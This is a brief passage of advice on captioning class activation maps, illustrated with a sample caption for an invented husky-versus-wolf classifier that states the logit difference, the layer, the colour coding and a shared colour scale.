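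All six fit in an ordinary caption, such as this one for the invented classifier: "Class activation map for the husky logit minus the full wolf logit, from the last convolutional layer. Husky was the predicted class and wolf the second most probable. Red marks evidence for husky and blue evidence for wolf. The raw peak is 8, and all panels use one colour scale from −12 to 12."
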